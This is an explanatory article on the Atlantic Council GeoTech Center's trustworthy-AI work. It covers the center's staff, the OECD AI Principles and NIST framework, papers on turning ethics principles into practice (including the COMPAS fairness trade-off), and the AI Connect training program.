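# The Atlantic Council GeoTech Center on trustworthy and responsible AI

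## The center, its people and the frameworks it draws on

The GeoTech Center is a technology policy group within the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank focused on international affairs, particularly relations between the United States and its allies. The center studies how new technologies and data affect society and geopolitics, and it advises policymakers on them. AI is one of its fields, alongside data, space and climate. Much of its AI work is on trustworthy AI. This work covers what properties a system should have before people rely on it, and how a government or company uses a general principle to make a decision about a particular system.

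### Origins and place in the Atlantic Council

The Atlantic Council launched the center on March 11, 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. In its announcement, the Council asked the center for strategies and policies that would ensure "technology for good" in machine learning, personalized medicine, nanotechnology, green energy, robotics, commercial space and synthetic biology. The founding partners were the consulting company Accenture, the Swiss security-ink maker SICPA, the Rockefeller Foundation and Carnegie Mellon University. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, joined as a corporate supporter.

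David Bray, the first director, gave his reasons for the center that same week in an Axios interview, *A center for shaping new technology* (2020). Bray said that technology would not strengthen open and pluralistic societies by itself and might favor autocratic ones. He did not want the pandemic to show that people are better off in a heavily surveilled state. The worry was political as much as technical, since a technology can work as designed and still leave democracies worse off. The center had not yet defined the "good" in its slogan when it opened, and Bray told Axios that defining it was one of the center's aims.

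The Atlantic Council's annual report page *GeoTech Center* set out a tighter focus for 2022 on AI, biotech, ransomware, data, space governance, satellites and quantum computing. By 2024 the center had narrowed this to AI, data, space and climate.

In May 2024 the Atlantic Council (2024) put the center and four other groups under one roof, the Atlantic Council Technology Programs:

- The GeoTech Center works on bringing emerging technologies into wide use for public benefit and on limiting their social and geopolitical risks.
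- The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) investigates information manipulation online.
- The Democracy + Tech Initiative studies how the funding, building and governing of technology affect rights and open societies.
- The Cyber Statecraft Initiative covers cybersecurity and conflict in cyberspace.
- The Capacity Building Initiative, which the Council created at the same time, runs training. It took in AI Connect, the program for foreign officials that the GeoTech Center had started with the US State Department.

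Much of what the Atlantic Council publishes on AI therefore comes from outside the GeoTech Center, mainly its work on the AI supply chain. In September 2025 Trey Herr, who directs the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, moderated Atlantic Council's *Truth and trust in the AI supply chain* (2025), a public discussion of how to measure and govern the trustworthiness of data, models, semiconductors, data centers, talent and capital. Trust in that discussion is largely about whether a buyer can depend on the suppliers and infrastructure behind a system, whereas the GeoTech Center's ethics work is about whether the finished system treats the people it affects properly. The Council's defense work is also separate from the Center's. Forward Defense, a Council program outside the five, ran the Commission on Software-Defined Warfare, which published its final report in March 2025.

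The boundaries are loose in practice. The DFRLab's website carries articles by GeoTech Center staff, and the Council has used the name "GeoTech Commission" for two bodies, one that reported in 2021 and another in 2026.

### The people

Before joining the center, Bray worked in government technology, including on the US Centers for Disease Control's response to the 2001 anthrax attacks. He was the center's director when the 2021 Commission reported. The Atlantic Council's *David Bray* page now lists him as a former fellow. By September 2025 he was a distinguished fellow at the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, and was still speaking on trustworthy AI. In *Testimony of Dr. David Bray*, Bray (2025) urged a House subcommittee to update existing laws, such as the Privacy Act of 1974, field by field and with a light touch, because the risks of AI differ by method and by application.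 He argued that computer vision and expert systems behave predictably and generative AI less so. This overstates the predictability of computer vision, which also learns from data and can fail on images unlike those it has seen, but his broader point about applications does not depend on the comparison.

Lloyd Whitman, a physicist who had worked at the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became senior director in June 2022 (Atlantic Council, 2022). Raul Brens Jr. was acting senior director by May 2024 and is now director. He trained as a geochemist and previously served as a US diplomat on nuclear nonproliferation, according to his Atlantic Council profile. In a February 2026 Atlantic Council article on AI infrastructure, Brens, Ryan Pan and Coley Felt argued that the test for governments in 2026 was whether they could carry out their AI strategies,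 not whether they had them.

Tess deBlanc-Knowles oversees the center as senior director of all five Technology Programs. According to the Atlantic Council's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles* page, she worked on federal AI policy at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, then the White House science office, then the National Science Foundation. Her own writing tends to focus on competition with China. In a December 2025 article for the Atlantic Council, she argued that selling high-end AI chips to Chinese companies would erode the US lead in computing power.

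Trisha Ray, associate director and resident fellow, previously worked on Indian technology policy at the Observer Research Foundation in India, according to her Atlantic Council page. She produces much of the center's recent country research. Her DFRLab author page lists a May 2026 report on the United Arab Emirates, written with Pan and Brens, and a July 2026 report on India's AI talent. In October 2026 she examined a new AI accord that relies on industry to regulate itself. According to the DFRLab's summary, she concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Her position is stricter than Bray's light-touch approach, and the center has no single position on regulation.

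Felt, an assistant director, works on AI and digital identity. Her July 2024 guide for policymakers on the ethics of AI-powered health technology appeared in *GeoTech Cues*, the center's series of short articles.

Julian Mueller-Kaler and Steven Tiell are relevant mainly for their earlier work. Mueller-Kaler led AI Connect as a resident senior fellow. He now directs the Strategic Foresight Hub at the Stimson Center and is chief of staff to its president, according to the center's *Julian Mueller-Kaler* page. Tiell, who works on data ethics, is a nonresident senior fellow, meaning he has a job elsewhere. The Atlantic Council describes him as the founder of Accenture's data ethics practice and as head of AI governance advisory at the software company SAS. He also wrote guidance on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for Singapore's financial regulator.

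Other nonresident fellows on AI policy also have industry jobs. Courtney Lang is a vice president at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Evi Fuelle leads global AI policy at Scale AI.

### Trustworthy and responsible AI

In describing its responsible AI program, the Atlantic Council defines responsible AI by core principles including human-centered design, transparency and accountability. The aim is for people to design and use AI "with public benefit in mind." The program addresses policymakers, who need ways to promote such AI, and technologists, who must build the principles into products from the earliest stages.

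Responsible AI in this sense is a practice of people and organizations. Trustworthy AI is the result they aim for, a system with properties that justify relying on it, such as safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. A hospital can use a trustworthy system irresponsibly, for example by using a well-tested diagnostic system on kinds of patients for whom nobody tested it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organization with 38 member countries, joins the terms in the phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI," and AI Connect based its aim on that phrase.

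### The OECD AI Principles

On May 22, 2019, ministers from OECD member countries adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and research had done the preparatory work in four meetings. The United States was among 42 countries that approved the text. Alexander (2019) presented the recommendation as consistent with the president's executive order on AI in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, written for the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

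The first half of the text contains five principles. In their current form they ask for the following:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by extending human abilities and reducing inequalities.
2. Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Fairness and privacy belong here, as do non-discrimination, data protection and labor rights, and the principle calls for safeguards such as human oversight.
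3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it affects badly should have the information needed to challenge its output.
4. Robustness, security and safety. A system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override it, repair it or shut it down.
5. Accountability. Organizations should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions, and should manage risks at every phase of a system's life.

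All but the first of these are addressed mainly to "AI actors," the OECD's term for everyone who plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including organizations that only deploy the system.

The second half makes five recommendations to governments. They should invest in AI research and development, and foster an inclusive ecosystem of data, computing and shared knowledge. Their rules should allow AI systems to be tested in controlled settings and should fit with other countries' rules. Governments should also train people and support workers whom AI displaces. Finally, they should cooperate internationally, including on technical standards.

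An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, not a law, and the OECD expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to implement it. The text calls for information about how a system reached its result only "where feasible and useful," and many other duties apply as appropriate to the context. The drafters wanted a text flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, but this means an organization can accept every principle and still not know what to do in practice.

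Governments have revised the text twice. In November 2023 they updated the definition of an AI system so that it clearly covers generative AI. In May 2024 they added language on misinformation, misuse outside a system's intended purpose, the ability to override or retire a system safely, and environmental sustainability. By then 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

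### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST is the US government agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2020 Congress directed it to produce guidance on AI risk, and after three workshops and two public drafts it published the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and any organization in any sector may use it. It adapts the OECD's definition of an AI system and uses the OECD's term "AI actors" unchanged.

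The framework describes a trustworthy system by seven characteristics. Such a system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure, and resilient when something goes wrong
- transparent, with someone accountable for it
- explainable and interpretable
- protective of privacy
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Most of these have a counterpart among the OECD principles. NIST adds four functions for organizing the work. Governing means setting policies and assigning responsibility, and it applies across the other three. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm. Measuring means testing and tracking those risks, and managing means deciding what to do about them and doing it.

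Version 1.0 is still the published text in late 2026, but NIST is revising it. NIST has also published a companion profile on generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure (April 2026). Some of the expected changes come from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A year earlier, governments had added misinformation and environmental sustainability to the OECD principles, which also name diversity and the reduction of inequalities. The United States still belongs to the OECD, so an American company that follows both documents may soon find that the OECD principles cover topics its own government has removed from the NIST framework.

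NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2, uses "super intelligence (SI)" where the agency used to write "AI". The framework also addresses the bulletin's subject, how to respond when a system malfunctions or someone attacks or misuses it.

### What the frameworks ask of a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that ranks patients arriving in the emergency department by urgency, using their notes and vital signs.

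Under the OECD principles, the hospital should tell staff and patients that the tool is in use. Nurses must be able to overrule it, and the hospital must be able to switch it off. If the tool ranks a patient low and the patient collapses in the waiting room, the family should get enough information to contest the ranking, so the hospital needs to keep records. The hospital should also check for discrimination and work with the vendor on risks for as long as the tool runs.

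The NIST framework arranges much the same duties as a sequence of steps. The hospital first names the person who is responsible for the tool. It then writes down the tool's purpose and the patients most at risk from errors, such as those who cannot describe their symptoms in English. It tests the rankings on its own past cases and counts missed emergencies separately by age, sex and language. Based on the results, it decides whether to use the tool, restrict it or send it back, and it keeps checking afterwards.

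Suppose the tests show that the tool misses 2 percent of emergencies overall and 4 percent among patients over 80, while nurses alone miss 3 percent and 5 percent. The tool does better than the nurses both overall and among patients over 80, but it is still twice as likely to miss an emergency in a patient over 80 as the average emergency. A more cautious setting for older patients would narrow the gap, but it would also move more minor cases ahead in the queue and make other people wait longer. Both frameworks require the hospital to find and address this problem. Neither specifies an acceptable gap or wait, so the hospital has to choose.

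### Publications and programs, by date

- From 2020: papers on turning ethical principles into decisions, with Tiell among the authors
- May 26, 2021: report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data (the 2021 Commission)
- 2022: AI Connect under way with the State Department
- June 27, 2024: conference with AWS on an allied approach to responsible AI
- July 29, 2024: Felt's guide to ethical AI in health technology
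- November 5, 2025: public launch of the Atlantic Council Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Commission)
- May 2026: report on the United Arab Emirates, the first in a series on emerging AI powers
- June 1, 2026: report of the AI Commission
- July 2026: Ray's report on India

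## Papers on turning ethics principles into decisions

Both frameworks left the hospital to decide how large a gap in missed emergencies it could accept for its oldest patients. Four papers from the GeoTech Center, published between 2020 and 2024, cover who should make decisions like this and how a principle such as fairness can guide them.

### Manning's case for common rules

The earliest paper is Robert Manning's *Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2020). Manning, a former State Department and intelligence official who worked in another Atlantic Council program, began with an engineering problem, that complex systems sometimes fail catastrophically because small faults set off larger ones. It is also hard to find out why an AI system failed, and therefore to decide who is liable. He wanted governments to agree on rules before AI spread further.

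He compared statements from the United States, the EU, the OECD and a semi-official Chinese body, and found five shared ideas: human control and benefit, safety, an explanation when a system fails, no arms race in autonomous weapons, and periodic review. The last two are missing from both the EU and OECD lists he reproduces, so the statements overlap less than this suggests.

Manning made four proposals:

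- a US presidential commission on data and AI standards
- a G20 mandate to negotiate norms, with a new mechanism to monitor them
- talks on AI governance between the United States, the EU and China
- an International AI Commission under the United Nations, which would set standards and arbitrate disputes

Manning pointed to 5G, where Chinese and Western companies settled on common technical standards, as evidence that rivals can agree. The comparison is weak because phones have to work on the same networks, so every manufacturer gains from a common standard, but a company gains much less from a common rule on explaining its decisions. Manning also called the translation of principles into policy "a daunting task" and did not explain how to do it.

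### From a value to a practice

*Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (Basl, Sandler and Tiell, 2021) addresses how individual organizations can turn ethics principles into decisions. John Basl and Ronald Sandler are philosophers at Northeastern University, and Tiell was the contributing editor.

By 2021 many companies and governments had adopted very similar AI principles. Adopting such principles takes little effort. If a bank commits to fairness but never works out what fairness requires of its loan software, nobody can check whether it has kept that commitment. Basl and colleagues call such commitments "ethics washing." The bank lacks normative content, meaning guidance on what it ought to do that is specific enough to follow.

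Their model is informed consent in medicine, which developed in four steps:

1. Value: respect for persons, who have rights over their own bodies and lives.
2. Principle: doctors and researchers must obtain informed consent, because this protects a person's autonomy.
3. Conditions: the patient receives the relevant information (disclosure), can understand it (comprehension) and decides without pressure (voluntariness).
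4. Practice: the hospital gives the information in the patient's primary language, for example, and does not obscure the risks.

Hospital ethics committees, review boards and professional organizations did most of the work on the last step. They had to settle how much a patient must understand, and how a doctor can give an opinion without unduly influencing the patient. The answers differ between emergency medicine and ordinary clinical practice, and they are still changing decades later. Basl and colleagues expect AI principles to need the same continuing work, by people who know the ethics, the technology and the field in which an organization uses it.

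The comparison with medicine leaves out a review board's power to stop a study. Few companies have an ethics body with that much power over a product. Basl did not expect companies to manage alone. "Regulation is going to have to come," he said in Northeastern University's *Why do companies struggle with ethical artificial intelligence?* (2021).

### Justice for a lender and for a social service agency

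In the report, justice rests on the equal worth and political standing of all people. Many narrower principles follow from that value, including equal opportunity, equal treatment, priority for the worst off and giving people what they deserve. Basl and colleagues ask which of these principles apply to a particular organization and its work, rather than which is correct.

A private lender must at least avoid discrimination and give people equal treatment and equal access. In practice it might encourage applications from diverse communities, explain refusals and submit to regular audits. If it has a history of discrimination, it may also owe something to the groups it excluded.

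A public social service agency has these duties too, but its mission is to help certain people, so it must also make benefits easy to get and favor the worst off. It should presume that applicants are eligible, look for people who have not applied, help with the forms, and offer an appeal.

A lender that rejects every incomplete application may be acting fairly, but an agency that does the same is failing the people it exists to serve, since those who most need help may be least able to complete the form. Software that automatically rejects incomplete applications could therefore be unjust at the agency even if it is fair at the lender.

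Principles can also conflict within one organization. For example, giving priority to the worst off sometimes means not treating everyone identically. The report's procedure is for the organization to identify every relevant principle, involve the communities most affected and justify any compromise. The procedure does not rank the principles, so two agencies could follow it and reach opposite results.

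### COMPAS and the choice between errors

The report's main example of such a conflict is COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Basl and colleagues wrote that it was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants but overpredicted reoffending by Black defendants and underpredicted it by white defendants.

Both statements can be true. For example, suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in each group later reoffend.

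| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Reoffenders missed | 5 | 15 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 15 | 5 |
| Others correctly cleared | 35 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

The tool is right about 80 people in each group. But it wrongly flags 15 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend, compared with 5 of 50 in group B. If judges detain everyone it flags, a person in group A who would not have reoffended is three times as likely to go to jail as a similar person in group B.

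The real figures follow the same pattern. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica's counts give an overall accuracy of 64 percent for Black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had inflated the share of reoffenders from 36 to 45 percent but had little effect on the error rates.

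Equal accuracy does not by itself conflict with equal error rates, though Basl and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. A tool that misjudges 20 percent of reoffenders and 20 percent of everyone else in each group is 80 percent accurate for every group, whatever share of the group reoffends.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that two standards of fairness conflict in most cases. The first is calibration, which means that a given score stands for the same probability of reoffending in every group. The second is that the score's errors are balanced across groups, so that reoffenders get the same average score in each group, and so do non-reoffenders. A score can meet both standards only if its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who reoffend.

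Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for tools that either flag a person or do not:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose a tool flags 80 percent of reoffenders, and 80 percent of the people it flags reoffend. In a group of 100 with 50 reoffenders, it flags 40 of them and 10 other people, so the false positive rate is 10 in 50, or 20 percent. In a group of 100 with 25 reoffenders, it flags 20 of them and 5 others, so the rate is 5 in 75, or about 7 percent. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

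Broward County is close to this situation. In Chouldechova's data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and a flag was roughly as predictive for one group as for the other. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, also objected that ProPublica's error statistics ignored the base rates.

Another explanation, from Basl and colleagues, is that the training data reflected years of overpolicing in minority communities. The two explanations are compatible because ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, so heavier policing would raise a group's measured base rate even if its members behaved like everyone else.

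Their practical conclusion, which does not depend on the mathematics, is that someone has to decide which error matters most. They considered the overprediction for Black defendants more important than equal accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar view of detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter more. Better prediction makes the choice less painful because, according to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), higher accuracy reduces the total unfairness to be divided among the competing criteria.

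### What transparency is for

Basl and colleagues approach transparency in the same way. An organization should first ask why transparency matters in a given case and to whom it is owed. A refused borrower needs to know what to change before applying again. A parole board owes a prisoner evidence that it made a good-faith effort to consider the details of the prisoner's life. An auditor has to find out whether a system uses race or a proxy for it. Researchers may want to learn what pattern a system has found, and the public may need some insight into the system before trusting it.

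The report describes four kinds of commitment:

- Interpretability: experts can trace how the system turns inputs into outputs.
- Explainability: the organization can give people an explanation that justifies a decision.
- Justified opacity: the organization explains why it uses a system that nobody fully understands, usually because it is more accurate.
- Auditability: someone regularly examines a set of decisions.

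Interpretability does not guarantee explainability. A lender may know exactly how much a postal code lowered an applicant's score and still have no good reason for using postal codes. The report therefore calls for both in lending. Interpretability may be enough for a drug discovery system, because the aim is knowledge. For a low-risk diagnostic tool, the report accepts justified opacity together with audits. This provides limited transparency, since a patient can learn that the tool is accurate on average but cannot tell whether it was wrong in their own case.

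### When not to use AI

Some decisions should not be left to AI even if it would be more accurate. The report's example is the criminal trial, where justice might require a jury of one's peers even if software could separate the guilty from the innocent more reliably. In other cases, the necessary data may not exist, or collecting it would be wrong. Some considerations are also hard to express mathematically, and some decisions need a person to take responsibility for them.

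Basl and colleagues more often want AI to support people such as social workers and doctors without replacing them. They give no test for telling these cases from ones where AI should not be used. The jury is an easy example because the tradition behind it is so strong. Parole is harder, and they criticize COMPAS without deciding whether parole boards should use such software at all.

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, found that defense organizations were publishing guidance on their AI principles but still neglecting to work out first which ethical requirements the guidance should specify.

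### Value spectrums

Tiell and Pesce Ares (2022), in *Principles to Practice*, offered a quicker method for people who design products. Both worked at Accenture at the time. Their method uses value spectrums, pairs of competing options with ">" between them, which they adapted from a 2001 manifesto on software development. The option on the left is the one to put first. Their fourteen examples include:

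- Collect relevant data > Any/everything possible
- Data expiration > Digital perpetuity
- Minimize harm > Maximize value
- Inclusive consideration > Utilitarianism

A team building a delivery app might use the second of these to decide how long to keep customers' location histories. Old data could help with future products, but it would make a breach more damaging. The team discusses this tradeoff, ideally with the people affected, and settles on something between deleting everything early and keeping it forever. It can then trace the feature back to the company's values and explain the decision publicly.

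The pairs vary in quality. Both sides of the choice about keeping data have reasonable arguments, but hardly any company would openly defend the right-hand side of "Manage internalities > Externalize internalities," which amounts to leaving others to bear the harm it causes. The spectrums are also less neutral than Tiell and Pesce Ares suggest. They write that no single answer is correct, yet every pair has a preferred side, and they call minimizing harm over short-term revenue "always the right choice."

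For the hospital, "Inclusive consideration > Utilitarianism" favors a more cautious setting for patients over 80, but it doesn't indicate how much longer other patients should wait as a result.

### From spectrums to policy

Tiell and Pesce Ares (2024), in *Policy on a Spectrum*, adapted the method for policymakers and added concrete measures. Each policy area now has a series of options, with the strongest ethical position on the left. The series on consent to data collection reads, from weakest to strongest:

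1. Non-transferable opt-in. A company that wants to use data for a new purpose must ask again.
2. Verifiable opt-in. The company records how, when and in what context the person agreed.
3. Progressive opt-ins. People can start as guests, and the company asks for personal information only when a function needs it.
4. Opt-out from data collection. People can refuse and still use the service, perhaps for a reasonable fee. They can also withdraw data they have already given, which may force the company to rework a model trained on it.

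The order looks odd at first, because an opt-out usually protects people less than an opt-in. The fourth option is strong because people who refuse can still use the service, although the fee could limit privacy to those who can afford it. The options also do not quite form a single scale, since a company could keep perfect records of consent and still exclude everyone who refuses. It makes more sense to combine them.

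Tiell and Pesce Ares compare the options with existing law. They say the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to get opt-in consent before processing people's data, to be able to demonstrate that consent, and to give notice of any new purpose. These requirements correspond roughly to the two weaker options, while the GDPR's right to erasure covers part of the strongest. Tiell and Pesce Ares overstate the role of consent, which is only one of several lawful grounds for processing data under the GDPR. A company can also rely on a contract with the customer.

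They describe the California Consumer Privacy Act as giving people a right to opt out, which is different from their fourth option despite the shared name. Under an opt-out rule, a company can start collecting data without asking and wait for people to object, so California requires less at the point of collection than even the weakest option on the spectrum.

The 2024 paper presents its method as an addition to the OECD, NIST and EU frameworks. Tiell and Pesce Ares argue that existing rules limit behavior but in most contexts do not prescribe specific actions. A spectrum shows which of two values a policy favors, and it lets an organization go beyond the legal minimum in anticipation of future law, which they call being "forward compliant." Boxes throughout the paper match individual articles of EU law to the options. No box does this for the OECD principles or the NIST framework, so readers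 who use either must work out the connection themselves.

### Trustworthiness and transparency

One of the 2022 spectrums is "Be trustworthy > Transparent." Tiell and Pesce Ares argue that companies can use transparency to distract people, whereas trust takes sustained effort, such as answering the phone immediately and training staff to respond to customers' privacy concerns.

This fits poorly with the 2021 report. If a bank owes a refused borrower an explanation, good telephone service does not meet that obligation, because the borrower may come to trust the bank and still not know why it refused the loan. The examples show how to win trust, which a company can do without deserving it. The OECD and NIST frameworks also treat transparency as one of the properties that make a system trustworthy, so it makes little sense to rank the two against each other.

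Basl and colleagues also accept opaque systems in some cases, and nothing they wrote conflicts with a warning against disclosure for show. The two papers disagree only where a person has a claim to an explanation. On that point, the 2024 paper agrees with the 2021 report, even though it keeps the ranking. Tiell and Pesce Ares now want an automated system's reasoning to be understandable, accessible and open to challenge when the system prevents someone from doing what they intended.

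### Deliberation and results

The 2022 paper also says that where a decision lands on a spectrum is "less important" than the deliberation behind it. Under that view, a company could hold a careful workshop, decide to keep all its data forever and publish an account of the values it weighed. This would be ethics washing by the 2021 report's standard, and the executive summary in the web version of the 2022 paper repeats the 2021 report's warning about it.

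The 2021 report is open to a similar complaint. In Northeastern University's article, Basl said of the report's advice to companies, "It doesn't tell them how to do any particular thing." But the report's process has to end in specific commitments and a way to measure whether the organization has kept them, while the 2022 process can end with the discussion.

The 2024 options fix much of this problem because outsiders can check many of them, such as whether a company lets people withdraw their data. Tiell and Pesce Ares also ask governments to consider restricting or banning AI where errors could deprive people of their lives or freedom, including in sentencing and parole. That is more definite than anything the 2021 report recommends on when not to use AI. But organizations can still choose their place on each spectrum, and much of the wording is soft, with companies urged to "strive" for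 a result.

Even the firmer rules leave difficult choices. The paper proposes regular studies of how a government tool affects protected groups. If a study finds a disparity, the agency should adjust the tool within a set period, such as thirty days. If the disparity lasts beyond a limit, such as three months, people should take over the tool's work until its disparities are no worse than those in human decisions.

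Suppose the hospital is public and applies this rule. The disparity between patients over 80 and patients overall is the same for its tool and its nurses in percentage points, but larger for the tool as a ratio (4 to 2, against 5 to 3). If the hospital switched the tool off, it would miss more emergencies among the patients the rule is meant to protect.

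## Teaching the OECD principles abroad: AI Connect and the 2024 allied conference

Many poorer countries have few officials with the mix of knowledge that Basl and colleagues thought necessary for putting AI principles into practice. The GeoTech Center tried to train more such officials through AI Connect, which the US State Department funded and which used the OECD AI Principles as its main text.

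### How AI Connect worked

The State Department paid for the program through the Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership, which gives foreign aid for digital networks and policy. The program's first aim was to promote the OECD Recommendation, and its second was to help low- and middle-income countries take part in international discussions of AI policy. Other countries built most of the AI systems these countries use and wrote the standards for them, so the second aim made sense even to someone who doubted the first.

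The program was open to people from richer countries as well as poorer ones from the start. In its early 2022 announcement, the Atlantic Council invited people from "likeminded advanced economies" with influence in AI. Participants from Singapore and Taiwan later attended a workshop in Vietnam.

According to the Atlantic Council's *AI Connect* page, the program had three lines of effort:

- monthly webinars on AI principles and their use in different sectors
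- regional workshops, with visits to local AI developers
- travel money for participants to attend international AI meetings

The first cohort began on March 31, 2022. Ramin Toloui, an assistant secretary of state, gave the opening lecture and called for human-centered AI policies that fit democratic values, the Atlantic Council reported. The curriculum followed the OECD text fairly closely. Three successive webinars covered research and development, digital ecosystems, and training for a changing labor market, all subjects of the OECD's recommendations to governments. Later webinars covered education, health care, cities and farming, and then individual regions.

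At the Prague workshop in November 2022, six participants presented AI projects from their own countries, including heart diagnosis in Slovakia and phone apps for Egyptian farmers, according to the Atlantic Council. All four workshops in the first cohort included a visit to IBM, Microsoft or both.

The second cohort began on March 27, 2024, with more than 100 participants from over 60 countries. The Vietnamese chamber of commerce gave its intended size as 150 (VCCI 2024). The Atlantic Council planned thirteen webinars for the cohort. The figure of 134 for the first cohort comes from *AI Connect*, a column in Bahrain This Week by a Bahraini member of the second cohort.

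| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | March 31, 2022 | March 27, 2024 |
| Participants | 134 | More than 100 |
| Webinars | 16 | 13 planned, 8 listed |
| Workshops | New Delhi, São Paulo, Prague, Nairobi | Ho Chi Minh City |

### The OECD, the G7 and UNESCO

The second cohort's webinar on April 10, 2024 compared the main international efforts to govern AI. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI Connect II webinar* page, Mark Latonero of the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, opened with the American contribution. He cited the NIST framework, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding White House document from 2022.

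Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI work, explained the principles and suggested ways for countries to cooperate through the OECD, including its AI Observatory and its working party on AI governance. Yoichi Ida, a Japanese official, had worked on both the OECD principles and the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023 to deal with generative AI. Ida described AI governance as a process in which governments revisit their rules as the technology changes. Justin Fair of the State Department argued that many organizations would have to contribute, each according to its mandate and strengths.

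Fair sees the OECD, G7 and UNESCO texts as complementary. The OECD principles cover AI in general, and the G7's Hiroshima Process adds guidance for organizations that develop the most advanced systems. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI comes with one method for assessing a country's readiness and another for assessing a particular system's ethical impact. Of the three bodies behind these texts, only UNESCO has most of the participants' governments as members.

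This division of labor is reasonable for a government with enough staff to follow all three texts, but Fair's answer does not help a ministry with two people working on AI decide which to use first.

### Human-centered AI

At an AI Connect II webinar on May 15, 2024, three speakers discussed AI that respects human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. The Atlantic Council's page on the webinar gives their positions.

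Evi Fuelle, then at the AI governance company Credo AI, wanted thorough tests and audits so that outsiders could evaluate AI systems. She also proposed a public registry showing where organizations use AI, which would make the technology's effects easier to assess.

Lilian Olivia Orero, a Kenyan lawyer who founded SafeOnline Women Kenya, was more concerned that developers in richer countries often train systems on data that do not reflect African conditions, which further excludes people who are already marginalized. She asked developers to consider diversity when designing systems, and infrastructure and cultural practices when deploying them. She also wanted more investment in local research.

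Venkatesh Krishnamoorthy managed the India office of BSA, a trade association for software companies. He argued that neither developers nor policymakers could manage high-risk uses alone, and that companies at every level of the supply chain had to balance innovation against risk.

The three positions are more compatible than they might seem. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi buys the emergency department tool from the earlier example, which the vendor trained on American patients. Fuelle's audit would find the errors that worry Orero only if the auditors tested the tool on patients in Nairobi. But the vendor may have no Kenyan records, and the hospital may have nobody who can run the test. Krishnamoorthy's shared responsibility would then require a contract specifying who collects the data, who pays and who can stop the tool.

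The panel's speakers agreed that industry, government and civil society must work together, but they finished with open questions, including what good AI looks like and which principles should guide audits.

Panelists at other sessions disagreed more openly. In July 2024 they debated whether measures such as labels on AI-generated content should be mandatory, according to the Atlantic Council. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy warned that too many labels could make people distrust all information, even when it is true.

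### The conference with Amazon Web Services

On June 27, 2024, the center and Amazon Web Services (AWS) held an invitation-only conference in Washington called "An allied approach in the age of AI." The Atlantic Council agenda lists speakers from the US government, five allied embassies and several companies, but none representing a low- or middle-income country.

The first panel started from the view that the allies broadly agree on principles, including regulation based on risk. The moderator's topic was whether they were ready to write that agreement into standards and institutions. The diplomats had different priorities, as the Atlantic Council reported:

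- Koichi Ai of Japan emphasized keeping a moral and ethical compass.
- Alessandro Gonzales of Italy warned that AI would increase inequality within and between countries.
- James Roscoe of the United Kingdom wanted to link AI to the UN's development goals and engage with developing countries, while gaining a competitive advantage through tighter alliances.
- Stephen Lang of the US State Department called for "digital solidarity," in which partner countries build the conditions to innovate together.

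Roscoe's two goals can conflict. If allies share their best computing and data only with each other, they gain an advantage partly by leaving other countries behind, which would add to the inequality that worried Gonzales. Gonzales also said, citing the International Monetary Fund, that AI would affect 60 percent of jobs worldwide. The IMF's estimate that year was about 40 percent worldwide and 60 percent in advanced economies, so his figure overstates the immediate effect on poorer countries.

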